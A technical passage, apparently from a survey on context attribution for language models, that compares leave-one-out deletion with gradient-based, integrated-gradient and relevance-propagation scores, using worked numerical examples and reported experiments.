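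Infidelity depends on which removals the average covers. If it covers only single-source removals, LOO scores have an infidelity of 0 by definition, and the Shapley values in the museum example have 2.67. If it weights all eight combinations of sources equally, LOO has an infidelity of 4 and the Shapley values have 2. All of LOO's error comes from the two combinations in which both reports are missing, where its prediction is too small by 4.

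The survey also gives a formula for the scores that minimise infidelity:

$$\tau^* = \mathbb{E}[z z^{\top}]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[z\,\Delta(z)]$$

For single removals, this formula returns exactly the LOO scores. For all eight combinations in the museum example, it returns 1.5, 1.5 and 1, with an infidelity of 1.25. For tiny random changes to the embeddings instead of removals, it approaches the gradient. LOO scores and gradients therefore both give the best linear prediction of the model's behaviour, but for very different changes to its input.

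### Human-marked evidence

Many evaluations use people's judgements as the reference. HotpotQA's annotators marked the sentences that matter for each answer, and Liu and colleagues calculated a second mAP with these sentences in place of the outliers. Their approximations could run 300 times faster than exact LOO while losing about 10% of this mAP. Exact LOO itself matches the annotations imperfectly, so a 10% loss relative to it does not mean that the approximations find 90% of the marked sentences.

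Unlike the first mAP, this second one measures how highly a method ranks the sources that annotators mark. In the museum example, an annotator would mark the two reports, which contain the date. Exact LOO ranks them second and third, behind the leaflet, so its average precision is (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58, although it measures the effect of each deletion without error. If a model answers from memory, the LOO scores shrink towards zero while the annotators' marks stay the same. A method that only searched the context for the text of the answer could score very well on this mAP.

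Sarpong and Commey call agreement with people plausibility, to distinguish it from faithfulness to the model. They also describe a test that relies on neither LOO nor annotators. Researchers plant a misleading cue in a text classifier's training data, confirm that the trained classifier uses it, and check whether an attribution method ranks the cue near the top. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiment with planted instructions works similarly. The correct answer in such tests is known, but they cover only the kinds of influence that researchers choose to plant.

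### Whether the altered input makes sense to the model

Unusual input, such as the end-of-sequence tokens in the tests of CAGE, can itself lower the probability of a response, which can distort any measure that removes text. Sarpong and Commey cite work on classifiers in which this effect could explain all of a method's apparent faithfulness. One remedy is to remove the high-scoring features from the training data, train a new model, and check whether its accuracy falls more than it does after random removals. This takes a lot of computation, and it tests a different model from the one being explained.

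In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define faithfulness relative to a model, a set of interventions (permitted changes to the input or the model's internal values) and a tolerance $\xi$. They require agreement, meaning that the change predicted by the scores is within $\xi$ of the observed change, and validity, meaning that the model's training included inputs altered in this way or otherwise prepared the model for them. They measure changes in a token's logit, its raw score before the softmax, but the definition also applies to log-probabilities.

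LOO scores satisfy agreement with a tolerance of 0 if the interventions are single deletions. The tolerance has to be at least 4 if the interventions also include removing both of the museum's reports.

Validity is harder to assess for deleted text. Madsen and colleagues discuss masked and replaced tokens, and their own model, Steerling-8B, meets the condition because it learned to fill in masked text. A strict reading of the condition seems too harsh for deletion, since it would rule out deletion for most ordinary autoregressive models, which are not deliberately trained to handle it. A prompt with one document missing is just a shorter prompt, and training includes texts of every length. Deleting a sentence is riskier when the next one depends on it, and removing half of the sentences at random will break up most paragraphs. On this view, the single deletions behind LOO are more trustworthy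 than the large random removals behind LDS, even though LDS covers more of the ways sources can combine.

High agreement with LOO doesn't show that a method's scores are valid, because the LOO scores may be distorted in the same way. If deleting a heading confuses the target model, the heading gets a high LOO score, and a smaller model that is confused in the same way will reproduce that high score. A more useful check is to remove the source another way, such as by blocking attention to its tokens, and see whether the score stays about the same.

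## Gradient norms and other first-order scores

Exact LOO scores for 40 sources take 40 extra forward passes. A single backward pass gives a derivative for every source and takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Researchers have built several scores from these derivatives, and some approximate the effect of deleting a source better than others.

### Fading a source out

To relate a derivative to a deletion, let each source $s_i$ have a deletion weight $w_i$, which is 0 when the source is fully present and 1 when it is removed. In the masking scheme of Liaw and colleagues, every token in the source has a survival weight of $1 - w_i$. Let $\phi(w)$ be the log-probability of the response with weights $w$. This is $\phi(0)$ with the full context and $\phi(e_i)$ with only $s_i$ removed, so the LOO error is $\phi(0) - \phi(e_i)$.

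A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its value there, plus its slope times the distance moved, plus terms with higher powers of the distance. A first-order method keeps only the slope. Since $w_i$ moves by exactly 1,

$$\text{LOO}_i \approx -\left.\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=0}$$

If the log-probability initially falls by 3 per unit of weight removed from the source, the estimate is 3. The estimate is exact if the log-probability keeps falling at that rate until the source is gone. Otherwise, its error is the sum of the higher-order terms, which some other methods include.

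This fade derivative has the same sign and unit as the LOO error. It is also additive, so the estimate for removing two sources together is always the sum of their separate estimates. In the museum example, removing either report alone had an effect of 0 and removing both had an effect of 4, and no additive score can give both numbers.

Liaw and colleagues used the size of this derivative as a filter. They gave a 1-billion-parameter model 12 short passages, one of which reported that a new ceramic coating turns blue when heated, and asked for the colour. The passage with the answer had the largest derivative, and deleting it also caused the largest fall in log-probability. They measured that passage's effect exactly and estimated the effects of the other 11. The test was easy, since the other passages were about unrelated subjects such as a bakery and a garden show. But the approach makes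 sense whenever a derivative can identify the main source but is too rough to measure its effect.

### Gradient times input

Most gradient methods take derivatives with respect to the embeddings, which requires no change to the attention layers. Let $x_j$ be the embedding of token $j$, and let $g_j$ be the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to it. One common score, gradient times input, multiplies each number in the embedding by its derivative and adds up the products:

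$$g_j \cdot x_j = \sum_k g_{jk}\, x_{jk}$$

This score is also a first-order estimate of the effect of a removal. If the embedding shrinks from $x_j$ to $(1-w)\,x_j$, the slope of the log-probability at $w = 0$ is $-g_j \cdot x_j$, so the score estimates the fall in log-probability when the embedding becomes zero. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) compared gradient scores with an erasure score that sets the embedding to zero. The score of a source with several tokens is the sum of the tokens' scores.

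However, setting a token's embedding to zero is different from removing the token, because it still occupies a position and attention heads can still give weight to it. Many current models, including the Llama family, also rescale each token's vector to a standard size before passing it to a layer. Halving an embedding therefore doesn't change the first attention layer's input. It only has an effect later, because the embedding is smaller relative to what the layers add to it. Gradient times input can thus be small for a token that matters a lot, even if the model's response to shrinking the embedding is linear.

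### The gradient norm

The score that context attribution papers usually use as a gradient baseline leaves out the embedding altogether and measures only the size of the gradient. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add up the absolute values of the derivatives for all the tokens in a source, which gives the $\ell_1$ norm. Liu and colleagues take the square root of the sum of squares, the Frobenius norm:

$$\lVert g \rVert_1 = \sum_{j \in s_i} \sum_k |g_{jk}| \qquad\qquad \lVert g \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{j \in s_i} \sum_k g_{jk}^2}$$

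Both papers follow Yin and Neubig, who used the $\ell_1$ norm for single tokens. Liu and colleagues describe the gradient of the response's likelihood rather than its log-likelihood. Using the likelihood multiplies every source's score by the same number, the response's probability, so the ranking within a context stays the same.

The choice of norm can change the ranking. Suppose one source has a single token with derivatives (4, 0), and another has six tokens with derivatives (1, 0) each. The longer source scores higher under the $\ell_1$ norm (6 against 4), but the shorter one scores higher under the Frobenius norm (4 against about 2.4). When tokens have similar gradients, the $\ell_1$ norm grows in proportion to the source's length, while the Frobenius norm grows with the square root of length. Both norms therefore favour long sources to some extent, whether or not their content matters.

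A more basic problem is that a norm discards the gradient's sign and direction. If a token has the gradient (3, −4), its $\ell_1$ norm is 7 and its Frobenius norm is 5, whatever the token's embedding is. But gradient times input is 2 for the embedding (2, 1), 0 for (4, 3) and −5 for (1, 2). Shrinking the embedding slightly makes the response less likely in the first case, has no first-order effect in the second, and makes the response more likely in the third.

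The Frobenius norm of the gradient is the fastest rate at which the log-probability can change when the embeddings move a small distance in any direction. The $\ell_1$ norm is the same rate when distance is measured by the largest change to any single number in the embeddings. Both norms measure sensitivity to the most effective small change, which may not resemble a deletion or even move an embedding towards that of another word.

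Suppose the museum's context also contains an outdated page with a different reopening date. The page's LOO score is negative, but its gradient norm could easily be as large as that of a report with the correct date, since small changes to either could shift the probability of the response. The outdated page would then rank near the top and lower the method's average precision. Yin and Neubig left the gradient norm out of a study with human participants partly because it does not show direction.

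### The error for one attention head

Even a derivative in the right direction can be far too small. The masking formula of Liaw and colleagues makes it possible to calculate by how much for a single attention head. (What follows is a hand calculation from that formula, not a result from their paper.)

Suppose that the head gives a token an attention weight of $p$, that the token's value is $u$, and that the head's output is $o$. If $r$ is the output without the token, then $o = pu + (1-p)\,r$. Solving for $r$ gives the change that deletion causes:

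$$r - o = -\frac{p\,(u - o)}{1 - p}$$

If the token fades by $w$ instead, the output changes by

$$o(w) - o = -\frac{w\,p\,(u - o)}{1 - w\,p}$$

At $w = 1$ this is the full deletion. Its slope at $w = 0$ is $-p\,(u - o)$, which is the first-order estimate. The estimate is therefore the true change multiplied by $1 - p$. It has the right sign but is always too small, and the error grows with the token's weight.

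Take two tokens with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 1 and 0, so that the output is 0.9.

| Token deleted | True change in the output | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.9, value 1 | −0.9 | −0.09 |
| Weight 0.1, value 0 | +0.1 | +0.09 |

The first token's effect is nine times as large as the second's, but their first-order estimates are the same size. The estimate for the first token is poor because, as the token fades, the softmax returns most of the lost weight to it. Halfway through the fade, its share has only dropped from 0.9 to about 0.82, and most of the drop comes near the end. The two estimates are the same size because fading every token by the same fraction leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the first-order estimates for all the tokens a head can see must add up to zero.

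The formulas also hold for a source with many tokens, if $p$ is the total weight on the source and $u$ is the weighted average of its values. For example, twenty tokens with weights of 0.045 each form a source with a weight of 0.9. The estimate for deleting any one of those tokens is too small by less than 5%, but the estimate for deleting the whole source is only a tenth of the true effect. Larger sources therefore make the approximation to LOO worse, although they reduce the problem of redundancy in LOO.

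Redundancy also affects the estimates. If two sources with the same value split the first token's weight, so that each has 0.45, deleting one changes the output by only −0.082, and the estimate is −0.045. Deleting the single source therefore has about 11 times the effect of deleting one of the duplicates, but its estimate is only twice as large.

Taking the slope at the other end of the fade, where the source has almost disappeared, does not help. For the token with a weight of 0.9, this slope is −9, ten times the true change. The average slope over the whole fade is exactly −0.9, and integrated gradients is based on this average.

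### What deeper networks add

In a full model with many layers of such heads, the raw scores and values in the masking formula also depend on the deletion weight from the second layer on, because the representations of other tokens already contain some of the faded token's content. Fading a source therefore changes both which tokens the later heads attend to and what information those tokens contain. The effects along different paths through the network can have opposite signs. They may cancel at the start of the fade but not at the end, or the reverse, so the estimate can be too small, too large or of the wrong sign.

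The softmax that produces the final probabilities adds another error. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and the response token's logit is 6 higher than the other's. One source contributes 8 to this margin, so without it the response token's logit would be 2 lower than the other's. Deleting the source cuts the token's probability from 0.998 to 0.12, which is a LOO score of about 2.1. But the slope of the log-probability with respect to the margin is 1 minus the token's probability, or about 0.0025, so the first-order estimate is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. This is about 100 times too small, even though the source's effect on the margin is linear.

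For a single response token, this error shrinks every source's score by the same factor and does not change the ranking, but it can change the ranking for a response of many tokens. In "The museum will reopen on 4 May", the model might copy the date with near certainty but split its probability between "reopen" and "open again". The gradient of the whole response then mostly reflects the choice of verb, whereas LOO gives a high score to a report that is the only source for the date. A gradient method may therefore rank a source that influenced the phrasing above the one that supplied the fact.

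### Attribution patching

The best-documented failures of first-order estimates come from research on model internals. In activation patching, which van Dort and Heuss used to study citations, researchers copy an internal value (an activation) from one run of a model into another. Each activation needs its own run, just as each source does in LOO.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of an unfinished project begun at the AI company Anthropic, replaces those runs with a gradient. Let $a$ be the activation, and let $m$ be the measure of the output, such as the difference between the logits of two possible answers. If "clean" marks the run that supplies the activation and "corrupted" marks the run that receives it, the estimated effect is

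$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Gradient times input is the special case where the activation is an embedding and the replacement is zero. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every activation in the model. For the largest GPT-2 model and a 100-token prompt, Nanda calculated that estimating the effect of every head at every position would be about 30,000 times faster than patching them one by one.

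Nanda compared the estimates with real patching on GPT-2 Small. The model has to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the correct continuation is "John". The estimates were good for the outputs of individual attention heads and for their queries, keys, values and attention weights. They were poor for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and for the first feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately before later layers combine the results.

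Both failures fit the idea that a linear estimate works for small changes. The model rescales the residual stream before each layer, so a change is small only relative to the rest of the stream, and replacing the whole stream is the largest change possible. In GPT-2 Small, the first feed-forward layer seems to act as an extension of the embeddings. Nanda suggests that embeddings are more discrete than continuous, since there are only about 50,000 tokens, so a linear estimate of the effect of changing one embedding to another is unlikely to be accurate.

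This is a bad sign for context attribution because gradient times input and the gradient norm both take derivatives at the embeddings. Deleting a source also removes everything the model computes at its positions, not just one head's output. The evidence comes from one type of sentence and one small, old model, so we can't tell from it how large the errors are in current systems. But the reasons for the failures apply to any transformer of this design.

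Redundant heads cause another anomaly. If researchers disable one of the heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the correct name, other heads change their attention to compensate. These adjustments are strongly non-linear. They cancel out over the full step from one prompt to the other but not at the starting point, so the linear estimate can mark a redundant head as important when real patching finds almost no effect. Nanda partly welcomes this because the method is meant for finding components worth studying, but it is an error if the goal is to approximate LOO. Someone who wants to credit both museum reports might welcome it too. However, gradients do not reliably reveal duplicates, since duplicates got small estimates in the single-head calculation.

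As a safeguard, Nanda proposes ranking the activations by their estimates and then actually patching the top ones. For a context, this would mean computing exact LOO scores for, say, the ten sources with the highest estimates, much as Liaw and colleagues did for the passage about the coating. This corrects sources that rank too high, but it cannot recover one that the first ranking missed. Dividing the estimate by $1 - p$ exactly corrects the error in a single head, and the forward pass has already computed $p$. This division would not fix the errors that arise between layers or in the final softmax.

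### Contrastive gradients and MIRAGE

A different way to improve gradients is to change the quantity whose derivative they measure. Yin and Neubig argue that a single score for a predicted word mixes together the reasons for its grammar, tense and meaning. When GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, which mainly explains why the next word ends in "-ing". They instead ask why the model chose one token $y_t$ over an alternative $y_f$, and take the gradient of the difference between the model's outputs for the two:

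$$g_j^* = \nabla_{x_j}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big)$$

With "crying" as the alternative, "dog" becomes important, and with "walking", "stop" does. If $q$ is a logit or a log-probability, contrasting the two tokens also avoids the error from the final softmax, because the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. However, the score then covers only the choice between those two tokens, which is narrower than what LOO measures.

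Yin and Neubig tested this on pairs of sentences in which one word decides which sentence is grammatical, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They checked whether each method gave a high score to the deciding word, here "Katherine". Contrastive scores generally did better than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction. This is encouraging for long contexts, but Yin and Neubig compared the scores with a grammatical rule, and a model may get the grammar right for some other reason.

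Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a citation method called MIRAGE on contrastive gradients. It first finds the response tokens that depend on the context. The model scores the response once with all the retrieved documents and once with none, while the text of the response stays fixed. For each token $y_i$, MIRAGE compares the two probability distributions over the vocabulary with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when they are identical:

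$$m_i = \sum_v P_{\text{ctx}}^i(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{ctx}}^i(v)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}^i(v)}$$

A token counts as context-sensitive if its score passes a threshold. Qi and colleagues either choose the threshold to match human annotations or set it one standard deviation above the mean score in the answer.

MIRAGE then traces each of these tokens to the context. It takes the token $y_i^{\setminus c}$ that the model would have produced at that point without the documents, and computes a norm for every context token $j$:

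$$a_j^i = \big\lVert \nabla_{x_j}\big(P(y_i) - P(y_i^{\setminus c})\big) \big\rVert_2$$

Both probabilities come from the run with the documents. For the museum, the pair might be "May" and "June". For each context-sensitive token in a sentence, MIRAGE keeps the three context tokens with the highest scores, or the top 5%, and adds the documents that contain them to the sentence's citations.

The first step is a real ablation, although it removes all the documents at once. The second has the weaknesses of any gradient norm. A document that favours "June" can score as high as one that favours "May", because the contrast sets which outputs are compared but the norm discards the sign that shows which one the document favours. The softmax error does less harm than in a gradient of the whole response, since MIRAGE ranks context tokens separately for each response token. Qi and colleagues note that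 the choice of method for the second step can strongly affect faithfulness, and that other attribution methods could replace the gradient.

MIRAGE also needs one backward pass for each context-sensitive token, on top of two forward passes. In one MIRAGE experiment, every question came with five documents. Exact LOO scores for the documents would have taken five extra forward passes, which is less computation than MIRAGE needs once it selects more than two tokens. Using gradients therefore saves no computation when there are only a few documents to score. MIRAGE does also show which words within a document have large gradients, and scoring individual words with LOO would take far more deletions.

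Qi and colleagues did not use LOO scores in their main evaluation. On short factual answers in five languages, they compared MIRAGE with people's judgements of whether each document supported the answer. MIRAGE agreed with these judgements 86.7% of the time with the calibrated threshold and 83.4% without it, against 84.2% for a large entailment model that worked from machine translations. On longer answers to questions from the internet forum Reddit, the reference labels came from an entailment model. With Zephyr, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 45.6 for MIRAGE and 30.6 for the model's own citations. With Llama 2, the scores were much closer, at 27.6 and 26.0. Both evaluations tested whether documents supported the answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about what caused it.

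The difference matters in one of the paper's examples. Zephyr generated the claim that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. According to the third document, entering the code stops the siren after someone has set it off by accident. The entailment model and Zephyr itself both cited this document, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count that as a success for MIRAGE because the document does not support the claim. But the claim looks like a misreading of the document, in which case a contributive method should have cited it. Deleting the document and scoring the sentence again would show whether the document influenced it, and would take one forward pass.

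## Integrated gradients, relevance propagation and higher-order expansions

A first-order estimate goes wrong when the slope of the log-probability changes while a source fades out. Adding up the slope over the whole fade removes the error. If $\phi(w)$ is again the log-probability of the response with deletion weights $w$,

$$\text{LOO}_i = \phi(0) - \phi(e_i) = -\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w_i}(t\,e_i)\,dt$$

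At the point $t\,e_i$, source $s_i$ has faded by $t$ and every other source is fully present. The equation holds for any smooth fade that ends with the source deleted.

This integral helps explain how methods that use less compute work, though there is no reason to calculate LOO scores from it, because one forward pass with the source deleted gives the same number. A context with 40 sources has 40 fades, which all start from the full context and share no other point. One backward pass at the full context gives the initial slope of every fade, but the slope halfway along a fade is useful only for that source. A method that needs far fewer than 40 passes must therefore follow a different path that serves all the sources, or get more information from the full context.

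### Fading every source at once

Integrated gradients uses a common path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method for neural networks in general. It starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or, for text, embeddings filled with zeros. It then moves in a straight line to the real input $x$ and averages the gradient along the way. For one number $x_k$ in the input and a model output $F$,

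$$\text{IG}_k = (x_k - x'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha$$

The simplest example in the paper shows why the average gradient can be better than the gradient at the real input. A function rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, although setting the input to 0 would lower the output by 1. The average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, so integrated gradients gives 2 × 0.5 = 1. When a function has only one input, following the straight line is the same as fading out that input, so the score must equal the effect of deleting it.

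With several inputs, the straight line fades all of them together. Applied to deletion weights, the method gives

$$\text{IG}_i = -\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w_i}(t, t, \ldots, t)\,dt, \qquad \sum_i \text{IG}_i = \phi(0, \ldots, 0) - \phi(1, \ldots, 1)$$

The second equation is a property called completeness. It means that the scores add up to the effect of removing everything.

In the museum example, let $u_i$ be the share of source $s_i$ that is present, and let the log-probability be $-6 + 4(u_1 + u_2 - u_1 u_2) + 1.5\,u_3$. This matches the original rule when each source is either fully present or absent. The slope with respect to $u_1$ is $4(1 - u_2)$, which is 0 when the second report is fully present and 4 when it is gone. Fading only the first report keeps the slope at 0, so its LOO score is 0. On the common path, the second report fades too, so the slope averages 2. Integrated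 gradients therefore gives the three sources scores of 2, 2 and 1.5, the same as their Shapley values.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. The first input is smaller at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the inputs, so integrated gradients gives it a score of 1 and gives the second input 0. The Shapley values are 1/2 each. Setting either input to zero brings the output to zero, so the deletion scores are 1 each. A source can therefore score 0 under integrated gradients even when the response depends on it entirely.

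Shapley values, the LOO error and integrated gradients can all be described using paths from an empty context to the full one. Shapley values average over the paths that add one source at a time, in every possible order. A source's LOO error is the change at the last step of any such path that adds that source last. Integrated gradients follows a straight line that increases all sources together, so every source is partly present between the endpoints.

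Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight-line path with a set of axioms. Methods that integrate gradients along a path are the only ones that always satisfy four of these axioms, including completeness, and the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. These theorems do not help in estimating LOO scores, because LOO itself fails completeness.

Integrated gradients also takes a lot of computation. Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations, each requiring about as much computation as three forward passes. Fifty evaluations take about as much computation as exact LOO scores for 150 sources, so integrated gradients saves computation only when the context has hundreds of sources or someone wants a score for every token.

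### A separate baseline for each source

Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline, so its scores depend on which baseline is used. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are 1/2 each. With a baseline of (1, 0), only the second input changes along the path, so the scores are 0 and 1, and the second input's score equals the effect of deleting it. Using a separate baseline for each input, changing only that input, would give every deletion effect exactly.

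Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, does this for words. The method, SIG for short, replaces one word with the mask token, a placeholder that models such as BERT learn to fill in during training. It then integrates along the line back to the real word, while every other word stays fixed. The scores for the numbers in the word's embedding add up to

$$\sum_k \text{SIG}_{ik} = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{\,i})$$

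where $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ is the sentence with only word $i$ masked. This is a LOO score with masking in place of deletion. (Enguehard then divides the scores by their overall size, which leaves their order unchanged.)

Enguehard used 50 gradient evaluations per word, although one forward pass on the masked sentence would give the same total. Scoring 2,000 film reviews for BERT took about five days on a single graphics processor. The integral divides a word's effect among the numbers in its embedding, but the final score adds these parts back together.

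SIG's results are still informative about the choice of path. Enguehard compared it with ordinary integrated gradients on three classifiers and three datasets of film reviews. One test masked the 20% of words with the highest scores and measured how far the prediction fell. SIG caused the larger fall in seven of the nine combinations of classifier and dataset. For BERT on SST, a dataset of single sentences from reviews, the fall was 0.392 with SIG and 0.345 with ordinary integrated gradients. The test removes several words together, so scores from single deletions are not guaranteed to do best on it. Enguehard explains SIG's advantage by noting that the path in ordinary integrated gradients passes through sentences in which every word is blended with the baseline, and such sentences may have no clear meaning or a different one from the original.

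Ordinary integrated gradients did much better with the mask token as its baseline than with the padding token, which fills unused space and has an untrained embedding. SIG performed similarly with either. Most autoregressive models have no mask token, so integrated gradients on these models has to use a baseline that has no particular meaning from training.

### A product of three inputs

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares deletion with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on the function $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$ at (2, 3, 4). The same function shows how all the methods covered so far differ when the baseline is zero and deleting an input means setting it to zero.

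| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| LRP, computed as $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| LRP, computed as $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

The output is 24, and setting any input to zero reduces it to zero. Gradient times input gives the right answer because the function is linear in each input when the others are fixed. For $x_1$, the derivative is 3 × 4 = 12, and 12 × 2 = 24.

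On the common path the inputs are $2\alpha$, $3\alpha$ and $4\alpha$, so the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $12\alpha^2$. Its average over the path is 4, which gives a score of 2 × 4 = 8. Integrated gradients divides the output among the three inputs, whereas deletion assigns the full loss to each of them.

Gradient times input is not always the better approximation. If the first input entered twice, as in $x_1^2 x_2 x_3$, the output and the effect of deleting $x_1$ would both be 48, but gradient times input would give 96. A token in a transformer affects the keys, the values and later layers, so its embedding routinely enters the same product more than once.

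### Relevance propagation and its two rules for attention

LRP starts from the model's output and passes it back through the network layer by layer. The part that each number receives is its relevance. In a linear layer, a number passes its relevance to the inputs that produced it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a number has a relevance of 8, and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its value, they receive 6 and 2. In general, if $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to output $j$,

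$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\sum_k z_{kj}\big)}\,R_j$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. One backward sweep scores every token, so it takes about as much computation as a single gradient.

The rule that You and colleagues examine gives half of a product's relevance to each of its two factors, which is why the brackets in the table matter. If the network computes $x_1 x_2$ first and then multiplies by $x_3$, $x_3$ gets 12, and the other 12 is split equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the network computes $x_2 x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets 12 instead. The two networks have the same outputs and the same gradients for every input.

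Sundararajan and colleagues call the missing property implementation invariance, which requires that two networks with the same outputs for all inputs get the same attributions. Gradients have it because the chain rule gives the same derivative however one divides the computation into steps. LRP replaces derivatives with ratios of finite amounts, for which the chain rule does not hold. LOO also has the property, since it uses only inputs and outputs, so a method without the property cannot match LOO on both versions of the product.

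Attention contains two multiplications. With the notation from the first section, let $Z$ be the scaled raw scores, $A = \text{softmax}(Z)$ the attention weights and $O = AV$ the head's output. AttnLRP, a version of LRP from 2024, gives half of the relevance at $O$ to the values and half to the attention weights. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax with a first-order expansion:

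$$R_{Z_{ji}} = Z_{ji}\Big(R_{A_{ji}} - A_{ji}\sum_{i'} R_{A_{ji'}}\Big)$$

The relevance that reaches the raw scores is split again, half to the queries and half to the keys.

CP-LRP, from 2022, is simpler because it treats the attention weights as constants. It sends all the relevance at $O$ to the values and none back through the softmax. The AttnLRP paper criticised this because a token can affect the output by changing where other tokens attend. For example, a heading may direct attention to the right paragraph while its own value adds little. Within that attention head, CP-LRP assigns the heading no relevance for directing attention.

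A hand calculation on the single attention head from the previous section, using the two rules as You and colleagues state them, shows what the rules do. The head's two tokens had weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 1 and 0, and deleting them changed the output by −0.9 and +0.1. CP-LRP gives them relevances of 0.9 and 0. If $p$ is a token's weight, $u$ its value and $r$ the output without it, deleting the token lowers the output by $p(u - r)$, while CP-LRP's score is $pu$. CP-LRP is therefore exact in this head when the remaining tokens contribute nothing, so that $r = 0$. It avoids the factor of $1 - p$ that made the first-order estimate for the first token ten times too small.

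AttnLRP assigns a relevance of 0.45 to the first token's value and the other 0.45 to its attention weight. The softmax rule then passes relevance back to the raw scores in a way that depends on their values. If the raw scores are 2.2 and 0, the first token's score gets about 0.1 and the second's gets 0. If they are 0 and −2.2, the attention weights are the same, but the first token's score gets 0 and the second's gets about 0.1.

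The softmax rule also violates implementation invariance, because adding a constant to every key shifts all the raw scores of a given query equally, which changes the attributions but not the output. You et al. describe the rules as conserving relevance, but in this example the softmax step receives a relevance of 0.45 and passes on only about 0.1.

### How the two versions compare with deletion

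You et al. first tested the bracketing problem on a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. They reduced the images to 14 by 14 pixels and left out the softmax, so that the network could compute either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$ with the same result. The two versions had the same weights and an accuracy of about 85%. For each image, they correlated the two versions' scores for the 196 pixels with each other and with the LOO scores, which they obtained by setting one pixel at a time to zero.

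LOO and integrated gradients each gave the same scores for both versions, while AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. AttnLRP's correlation with LOO was 0.07 in one version and −0.07 in the other, so its scores were almost no help in predicting the effect of deleting a pixel. Integrated gradients was an even worse approximation. Its correlation with LOO was −0.37, so it tended to give higher scores to pixels with lower LOO scores. Implementation invariance is therefore not enough to make a method match LOO.

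The negative value needs some caution because You and colleagues first scale each set of scores to sum to 1. If they do this by dividing by the sum, the scores in a set with a negative sum change sign, and so does their correlation with LOO. Integrated gradients scores have a negative sum whenever the output is lower for the real image than for the baseline. It is unclear how often this happened, but it could push an average correlation towards zero or below.

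The second experiment used BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. One version was trained to classify SST sentences and another to classify the longer film reviews in IMDB. The researchers used the attention mask to remove one token at a time and measured the change in the logit of the predicted class. They also calculated two deletion curves for each method, one from removing the highest-ranked tokens first and one from removing the lowest-ranked first. The table gives the average correlation with LOO and the gap between the areas under the curves, where a larger gap is better.

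| Method | SST: correlation | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact LOO | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with LOO much better than AttnLRP does, though its correlation of 0.52 leaves most of the variation in the LOO scores unexplained. On IMDB, the two methods agree with LOO almost equally well. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more correlated features.

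They attribute AttnLRP's disadvantage to the softmax rule, which they suggest can fail in two ways. When all the raw scores are close to zero, a head spreads its attention evenly by default, and the rule may give relevance to tokens whose removal would change nothing. When the raw scores are large but similar, attention is also even, but removing one input may have a large effect that a first-order expansion misses. However, CP-LRP leaves out both the softmax rule and the equal split between values and attention weights, so either change could explain the improvement.

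To find out in which layers the difference arises, You and colleagues applied CP-LRP's rule to some of BERT's 12 layers and AttnLRP's rule to the rest. On SST, using CP-LRP's rule in the first six layers raised the correlation only from 0.22 to 0.29. Using it in the last six raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly higher than when it was used in all 12. When it was used in just one layer, the correlation was highest for the tenth, at 0.32.

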